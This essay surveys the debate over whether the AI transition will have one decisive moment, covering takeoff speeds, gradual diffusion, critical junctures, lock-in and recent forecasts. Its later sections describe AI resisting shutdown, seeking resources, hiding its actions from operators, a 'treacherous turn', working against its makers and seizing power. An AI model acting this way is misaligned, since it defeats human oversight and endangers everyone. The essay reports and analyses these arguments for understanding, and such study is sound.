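# The argument that the AI transition has no single decisive moment

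## What would count as a decisive moment

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect the long-run future to depend on one event or one short period, usually the arrival of AI that matches people at intellectual work, or the point at which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. They think the outcome is open before this decisive moment and largely settled after it. Sceptics answer that a technology changes the world through diffusion, meaning its spread through use by people, firms and governments, along with the changes in work and rules that such use requires. Diffusion involves a great many people and has bottlenecks, which are slow steps that hold back the whole process however fast the other steps become, so the sceptics doubt that any one moment decides very much. A third group agrees that the change will be gradual but still worries, because a gradual process can also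 have an irreversible outcome.

It is hard to say who is right, partly because "there is no decisive moment" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support the others.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he held that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The term now covers any runaway rise in AI capability that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

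Good's argument gives an order of events but no timetable. The chain of machines could take a week or a century, depending on how hard each improvement is. Vinge (1993), a science-fiction writer and mathematician, quoted Good at length in *Technological Singularity*. Vinge treated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a single event, expected it between 2005 and 2030, and thought it might sweep away the old human rules "in the blink of an eye". Vinge believed people could not prevent this event but could set its initial conditions.

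The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a more careful argument. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, dropped the word "singularity" as too muddled and kept the intelligence explosion. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, and takeoff is the passage to it from roughly human-level AI. Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that is likely to rush straight through "Humanville Station". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeoff, gives the formula behind the image:

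rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays flat, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, growth is only linear. So recursion alone does not produce an explosion, and a lot depends on recalcitrance, which nobody has measured well. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to last between minutes and a few years than to last decades. The guide concludes that the argument fails, mainly because it gives too little reason to expect a single project to reach crossover soon.

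Besides raising concerns about speed, Bostrom argued that humankind's fate would depend on a superintelligence as the gorillas' fate now depends on people, and that humans' one advantage is moving first. Bostrom also asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Some sceptics think this ancestry discredits the idea. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace today's debate to Vinge and the science fiction of the 1990s, and suggest that the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been messy ever since. Their point about the Industrial Revolution is better than the one about ancestry, because Good was writing decades before the 1990s and an idea that comes from fiction can still be correct.

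### Thresholds that move

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose testing for it with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set it lower, at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has set it higher, at a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists several such definitions and criticizes them for treating human cognition as general.

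The upper threshold also varies. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Measuring from the level of the median person to that threshold gives a much longer takeoff than measuring from the level of top experts to a little above it, even for the same machines. Capabilities also develop unevenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are.

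There may be no day on which everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. This is a problem for anyone who treats that day as the decisive moment, but it doesn't refute the broader idea that there will be one. Defenders of that idea can choose a threshold with a clearer test, such as AI doing all AI research without human help.

### Lock-in and critical junctures

A moment is decisive only if its results last. They could last through lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several routes to lock-in. AI supporters of a regime might have fixed values and stay loyal indefinitely, unlike human supporters, who can change their minds. Advanced AI could also let states make commitments they cannot revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even when retaliation hurts them too.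 And a world government with no competitors could keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

In path dependence, which is weaker than lock-in, earlier steps make some later outcomes more likely and others harder to reach. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that lock-in often results less from technical merit than from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate. One early choice it gives as an example is whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or keep the model behind a paid interface. That choice already shapes who can build on AI. But a company can still choose differently for its next model, so for now this looks like path dependence without lock-in.

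Political scientists call the periods when such paths begin critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful actors have more options than normal. Their choices then start a path-dependent process that narrows the options again. Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, likewise says that important actors' decisions, made under uncertainty, select one path over the others.

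"Short" here means short relative to the process that the juncture starts. Capoccia and Kelemen would accept a decade as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. By that measure, a twenty-year AI transition could be a critical juncture if its effects lasted for centuries. This is a problem for anyone who argues that nothing decisive will happen because the transition will take decades. Capoccia and Kelemen also caution, in the sceptics' favour, that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that an old constraint will return and limit what the actors can do.

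They also insist on asking which institution a juncture affects. A crisis can reopen a country's party system and leave its form of government alone, so the claim that AI is a critical juncture is incomplete until someone names the institution. A juncture also doesn't have to produce change. Leaders of some European democracies between the wars made decisions during crises that helped prevent a breakdown of democracy, and those crises were junctures just as much as the ones that ended in dictatorship.

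A tipping point, unlike a critical juncture, occurs when a cause that has built up over a long time passes a threshold. The result can be sudden, but its odds had been rising steadily, and no brief period gave anyone unusual influence. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, might follow this pattern and end in an abrupt crisis without a critical juncture at any point.

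Unlike a decisive moment, a critical juncture raises the stakes of choices without settling everything, and there can be several. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes may be a better image than a single step change when human-level AI arrives. Their reason, quite unlike the usual sceptical one, is that AI progress might keep accelerating after AGI, with one upheaval following another.

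### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the AI transition has no decisive moment could be making any of these claims:

- The change is not abrupt.
- No single choice or actor settles the outcome.
- No date has much more influence over the outcome than other dates.

A gradual change can still have a decisive moment, as the spread of driving on the right shows. Capoccia and Kelemen recount that Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794 and that Napoleon's conquests later spread the French standard across much of Europe. If we simplify the history a little and suppose that the Paris rule made the rest inevitable, then one authority settled the change, and one date mattered far more than the others, even though the change was gradual.

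Capoccia and Kelemen borrow an example from the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which all the cars on an island arrive at about the same time. Drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random until one side gets ahead, and then everybody else joins it to avoid collisions. If this takes a week, the change is abrupt and the first few days have far more influence than any later ones, but no single driver or choice determined which side they all ended up using.

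Finally, imagine a transport minister who can switch sides by decree in a country with so few cars that switching costs almost nothing. Traffic moves over overnight, and one person decides. But the minister could do the same next year or in ten years' time, and could undo it just as easily, so no date is special. (Once the country has built its junctions and buses for one side, this stops being true. The early dates gain influence because the later ones have lost it.)

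A fast takeoff led by a single project, as Bostrom describes, would make all three claims false, which is probably why people often treat them as one claim. Much of the evidence bears on only one of them. If hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI, that supports the first claim, but the slow change might still result from one law or one company's design choice. The third claim is the hardest to test because it compares the influence of people now with that of people who don't exist yet. Philosophers address it when they ask whether the present is the most influential time in history.

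### Gradual can still be fast

Even the first claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a gradual change can still be fast. "Gradual" describes the shape of a change, not how long it takes, but people debating AI have confused it with "slow" for years.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the main source of both the confusion and the most useful definition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely ("slow takeoff"), and thought slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would already transform the world.

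To make this testable, Christiano proposed that takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before that one year starts because, in a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

If output grows at a constant yearly rate g and doubles in four years, then (1 + g)⁴ = 2. So g = 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 0.19. A four-year doubling therefore means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano added a similar condition for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and the same sum gives the other rates:

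| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% (close to the recent world average) |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff allows the one-year doubling of world output to come immediately after the four-year doubling. Output would then quadruple in five years, whereas 3% annual growth would increase it by about 16%. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this definition alongside Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Others use "fast" for anything that takes months or less. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to call the takeoff slow.

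The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends replacing "slow" and "fast" with the clearer terms "smooth" and "sharp". *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still dangerously steep to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

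Christiano's definition concerns only world output. It doesn't specify who makes the important choices or when. Some people who expect a sharp takeoff don't expect an economic boom before it. If they are right, the outcome could be settled before growth figures showed anything unusual.

The most commonly proposed turning points are the arrival of AGI, the full automation of AI research, one company or state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a loss of human control over AI systems, an AI-assisted seizure of power, the replacement of most human labour, and the creation of the first lasting rules and institutions for AI.

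## The case that AI changes society by gradual adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that none of these events will settle the future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. They think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. Gradual change is their median expectation, and they put no probabilities on it. Their view is also partly a recommendation, because they think people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control.

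### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI from progress in using it. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms have to adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage and a way to measure it. The last column of the table adds the speed limits from the essay.

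| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | The need to learn from real use, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Habits and ways of working |
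| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

The argument depends least on limits to the invention of new AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that herding around fashionable ideas slows AI research, as it did when researchers sidelined neural networks for decades. But they think their conclusion holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

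They explain the limit on innovation by comparing two systems that improved through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could scale up each round. Learning is also slow in many workplaces, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down and an AI system has to pick it up on the job, often separately in each organisation.

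People also need time to change their habits, and firms need longer. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around it. Slow adoption in turn slows product development, because developers learn what to build next from how people used the last product.

These delays are longest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, has a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testers can't anticipate every condition in which a complex model will be used, so adoption in such fields lags decades behind innovation. But hospitals were already using Epic's tool when it failed, so the case is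 good evidence that institutions should adopt AI slowly in dangerous settings and weaker evidence that they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will automate a large part of the economy at one particular time. Once machines do a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, its arrival keeps getting later as the kinds of work that are valuable change. They expect much of the new work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Their argument assumes that people will always do some valuable task better than AI, which those who expect full automation deny.

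### Why AGI would not be like the bomb

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this framework to AGI, the most popular candidate for a decisive moment. AI companies pursue AGI much as the Manhattan Project pursued the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because its use had immediate consequences, helping to end the Second World War and beginning a new world order. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will have neither property.

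They argue that every definition of AGI rests on a system's effects, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and that each kind of definition fails. Effects depend on the world as much as on the system. For instance, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Internal workings are hard to observe. Behaviour in tests is easy to observe, but developers can build systems that pass without being useful. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it a kind of AGI and others saw a marginal improvement, whereas nobody disagreed in this way about the first nuclear explosion.

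This is a good reason not to wait for an announcement, but an event can be decisive without being visible. In the simplified story of the Paris keep-right rule, nobody in 1794 could have known what the city had settled. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that a powerful system's effects on society are still undetermined on the day of its release, because they depend on what people then build, permit and forbid. If that's right, the arrival of AGI doesn't settle the outcome and so isn't a decisive moment, however clearly we define AGI.

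*AI as Normal Technology* gives a similar answer to the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI technology, mostly in private companies, so nobody can keep the methods secret for long. The paper argues that it matters more which country uses AI most effectively across its economy. But this answer covers only economic strength. The paper leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That's a big omission if the question is whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would probably involve weapons or cyberattacks. Armies also have slow bureaucracies, but they can adopt AI without waiting for civilian institutions such as law firms and hospitals to reorganise.

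Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up AI research without limit, but they concede that they could be wrong, in which case it might bring some discontinuities in AI's impact even if diffusion stayed slow. They want early warning systems for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why they otherwise say so little about the subject. In their view, the main bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

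In a footnote to the guide, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a crux, and his reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. The footnote suggests he is at least right about the crux, because self-improvement wouldn't change the odds if all the important limits were external.

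### Capability and power

Even a very capable system might do little harm if nobody gives it the means to act. Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Unlike capability, power depends on what people connect the system to and let it do. They criticise Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI". His definition lists abilities such as proving unsolved theorems alongside permissions such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

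On this account, people lose control of AI only if its capability turns into power and that power works against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they work on the second through alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, doubt that alignment can provide much protection, and want to limit AI's power with methods that engineers already use. Operators can give each system access only to what its job requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

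The distinction is useful because it explains why people don't automatically lose control when AI crosses a capability threshold. But some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that could persuade people to act against their own interests might use that ability to gain access nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at that kind of persuasion, so their reassurance depends partly on a forecast about capability.

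Hacking raises the same problem for people who argue that AI changes society by gradual adoption, and the evidence against them is stronger here. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies hadn't released the models involved. They are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong.

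Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's benefits and risks come from deployment, not development. They could reply that the companies gave these models too much access and that a better test environment would have contained them. Such limits follow from the distinction between capability and power. I think most engineers would agree with this reply.

But accepting the reply means giving up the important idea that society can watch a system in use, and adapt to it, before the system can do damage outside the laboratory.

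### A contract that needed a date

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main early investor, required OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived, because Microsoft had rights only to technology that came before it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also defined AGI financially, as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under new terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, whether or not AGI came first. The companies changed the deal again in April 2026 so that the revenue payments run to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed most of the effects a declaration could have.

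The history fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is too vague to serve as a milestone. Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, yet they tried using a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, and ended up with calendar dates. The history fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, because a declaration could have cost Microsoft a great deal while the clause was in force. A threshold with no natural significance can still matter if people write it into a contract or a law, which gives influence to whoever can declare that it has been reached.

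Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can matter even without a contract. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, a co-author of *AI as Social Technology* asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

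### AI among markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi's essay also argues against a decisive moment on grounds that don't depend on slow adoption. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had already argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi develop the alternative view that AI is a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, and compare it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy.

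All of these work by simplifying. A price or a census category summarises a complicated reality so that many people can act on it, and a language model does something similar with a huge amount of text. Every summary leaves out information, and what it leaves out affects who gains and who loses. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't need to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could then mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them.

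Farrell and Shalizi argue against the idea that AGI will replace bureaucracy with something that simply carries out its leaders' wishes. An optimiser needs a single measure of success, but public agencies pursue goals that have no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed, and more computation wouldn't have settled which mattered more. Statistical models also achieve good average performance by doing worse in unusual cases, which are often the ones an official most needs to notice. People will also keep gaming the system. If Chinese leaders use AI reports to judge local officials, the officials will try to influence what the AI reads, just as they already manipulate economic statistics.

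The argument that politics would continue after AGI is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a decisive moment. A ruler who wants total control needs only subordinates who reliably impose the trade-off the ruler prefers, even if it isn't objectively the best one. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might increase the power of central officials. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy full of language models will be harder to control than either its critics or its supporters expect. They say they aren't trying to predict the future.

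### The view in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the normal-technology position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit society's transformation more than capabilities will. They place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to sweep away all obstacles. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

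Fast progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute this position. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their guide that their forecast of slow change never depended on capabilities stalling, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Their position is consistent, but it means capability results can hardly count against the forecast, so the evidence has to come from how quickly people and institutions change.

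The restatement also treats bottlenecks differently. If somebody predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic can answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should start there, by asking whether drug testing can become faster. This is sensible, but it treats slow institutions as a problem to solve, while the original argument relied on them to keep change gradual. Successful reforms would make these institutions less able to slow AI's effects.

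They also take recursive self-improvement more seriously and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, though their first results suggest that agents can't yet. They think that adapting to AI will require dramatic institutional change during a turbulent period, which sounds a lot like a critical juncture. Someone could accept everything in the restatement and still think that the next few years are unusually important.

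### Slow averages and rare events

Diffusion is mostly about what happens on average, across many firms and many years. A slow average is compatible with a sudden event that has permanent effects. Suppose that AI adds a little to economic output every year for thirty years, and that each year also carries a 1% chance of some irreversible AI catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Figures for growth and employment might look perfectly normal until the year it happened. A slower transition means more years of exposure, although it also gives people more time to reduce the yearly risk. (The 1% is only an illustration. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates for AI because there is no useful set of past events to base them on.)

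Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded the main point, which is that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They did so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their case against catastrophic misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that software has for years been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and that it became a core tool for defenders. But they also recall that attackers had the advantage for a while when malware first spread across the internet, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

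Whether defenders will cope as well with AI is a separate question from how fast companies adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. So even good evidence that AI spreads slowly through offices is little help in judging whether a single attack or accident could do permanent damage.

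### Who is able to choose

*Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic outside reading that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces their view to one prediction and one choice. They predict that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop and skimp on safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that we can choose to keep AI as a tool, whatever its capabilities, but no single company can make that choice for its industry. A company that wants to keep people in charge might still hand over more decisions to AI because its competitors are doing so and getting faster results.

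Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem with known remedies. The steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation industries all went through such races, because companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Regulators ended the races by making the companies bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless companies often lose in the market even without regulation, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety results and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

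Market forces and regulation work best at making a technology safer when an accident is easy to see and to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble it and others to resemble transport. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and market forces didn't align their revenue with the public good. Regulators were slow to act, partly because it is very hard to show that a particular feed caused a particular harm. An AI system that gradually takes over a firm's decisions seems closer to social media than to transport, because it may make the firm more profitable without causing any identifiable accident.

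On competition between countries, "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI accidents with nuclear power accidents. A country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself, so countries never raced to build reactors recklessly, although they did race to build nuclear weapons. The paper predicts that countries will likewise avoid a race to adopt AI carelessly. It allows that a government in a great-power conflict might accept the damage at home so that its AI industry wins, but in April 2025 it reported no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI. The comparison doesn't cover AI failures that cross borders, and the test attacks of 2026 reached government websites in more than one country.

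## The case that one short period will decide the outcome

Most people who expect a decisive moment would agree that hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt technology. They just think that events inside a few AI companies will settle the outcome first. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI takes over the research that produces better AI.
2. Capability then rises far faster than governments and other institutions can react.
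3. The resulting systems, or the people who command them, can overpower everyone else.
4. What the winners want then persists.

If all four premises are true, the outcome is undecided until AI takes over the research and settled soon afterwards. But few authors weight the premises equally, so evidence against one version of the argument may not weaken another.

### Bostrom and the first project to finish

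Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument its modern form in 2014, and his version depends mostly on speed. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival has got far, but if it lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up. Bostrom thought that a project that won quickly could form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and that its goals could then last indefinitely.

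Those goals might be bad for two reasons. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system kind. He also argued that very different goals give a system reasons to do the same intermediate things, such as preventing its own shutdown and acquiring resources. Even an AI with a trivial aim would therefore have a motive to take power from people who might interfere with it.

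Bostrom argued that people can't rely on watching AI in use and adapting to it, as the sceptics hope to, because an AI with bad goals does best, while it is weak, by behaving well. It would turn on people only once it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Ten years of good conduct in hospitals would then be little evidence of safety, because a hostile system waiting for its chance would behave just as a safe one does. The weak point in this argument is that a system has to be quite capable before it can carry out such a plan, and less capable systems will probably attempt it badly and get caught. How much warning people get depends on how long that stage lasts, and so on how fast AI improves.

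### Only one chance

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make an argument that depends much less on speed. It relies mostly on the claims that a superintelligence could overpower everyone and that today's training methods don't let developers choose the goals a system ends up with.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. They argue that developers can study their mistakes and try again only in the first period, because a serious mistake in the second is final. Developers therefore have to invent and test every method of control in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first attempt and in conditions that nobody could reproduce in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers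 can test for years on the ground but may have no way to repair after launch if a fault appears only in space.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a small difference in capability can reverse a system's behaviour. He was answering the objection that a system just short of the dangerous level should closely resemble one just past it, so the last few tests should show how the dangerous one will behave. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would hold back, because its operators would notice the rest, but one that could hide everything might act.

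He also pointed to nuclear chain reactions, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.999 neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and the expected number left after 10,000 generations is 1,000 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If each produces 1.001, which is 0.2% more, the reaction explodes, and the expected number is about 22 million.

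The example shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. But the physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutron multiplication factor as it approached 1 and had control rods ready, so they crossed the threshold safely and as expected. The analogy is frightening for AI only if nobody can measure how close the threshold is. At present nobody can measure this reliably, and that supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than the analogy itself does.

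Their argument is about the order of events, so it could apply even if AI took thirty years to become dangerous. Slower development would give people more time to prepare, and perhaps more warnings like the test attacks of 2026, but it wouldn't give them a second try.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a month-by-month story. AI takes over coding and then research at a leading American company, and evidence emerges that the company's best system is working against its makers. A small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it and humanity eventually dies. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and builds safer systems, which leave a few people with enormous power. The story is a very clear example of a decisive moment because one decision separates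 the two futures.

AI 2027 aims for accuracy and doesn't recommend either of its endings. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. They rely most on the automation of research, and most of their later forecasting is about when that will happen.

In the scenario, takeoff runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

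In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

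In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

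That is a big change in under three months. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate. This is evidence that research is speeding up, but it's also a reason not to trust the model's new dates very much. They call their own analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

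These forecasts also cover only the first half of the argument, because trends in coding or research speed can't show whether the resulting AI could overpower a state or whether its aims would last.

### What Christiano changed his mind about

Paul Christiano's recent estimates matter more than most because he was the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. In his 2018 essay, he argued that before anyone built a powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse one, and he responded to the usual arguments for expecting a jump.

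One of those reasons was that humans have far more power than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a great deal of usefulness could appear at once when humans evolved. AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. He also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. He thought investors made a jump less likely too, because if they would spend a given sum on an AI that could take over the world, they would have spent half as much six months earlier on one that could only transform it.

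He expected that AI would first raise economic growth to perhaps 50% a year, and that raising it to 100% would take years more, rather than months or decades. He later put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

Even so, Christiano warned in 2018 that the whole process might take only a few years and that people could easily fail to prepare. His gradualism already allowed for an intelligence explosion. In the 2021 exchange, he described AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again in another six months, and then again in three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), though real bottlenecks would stop this at some point.

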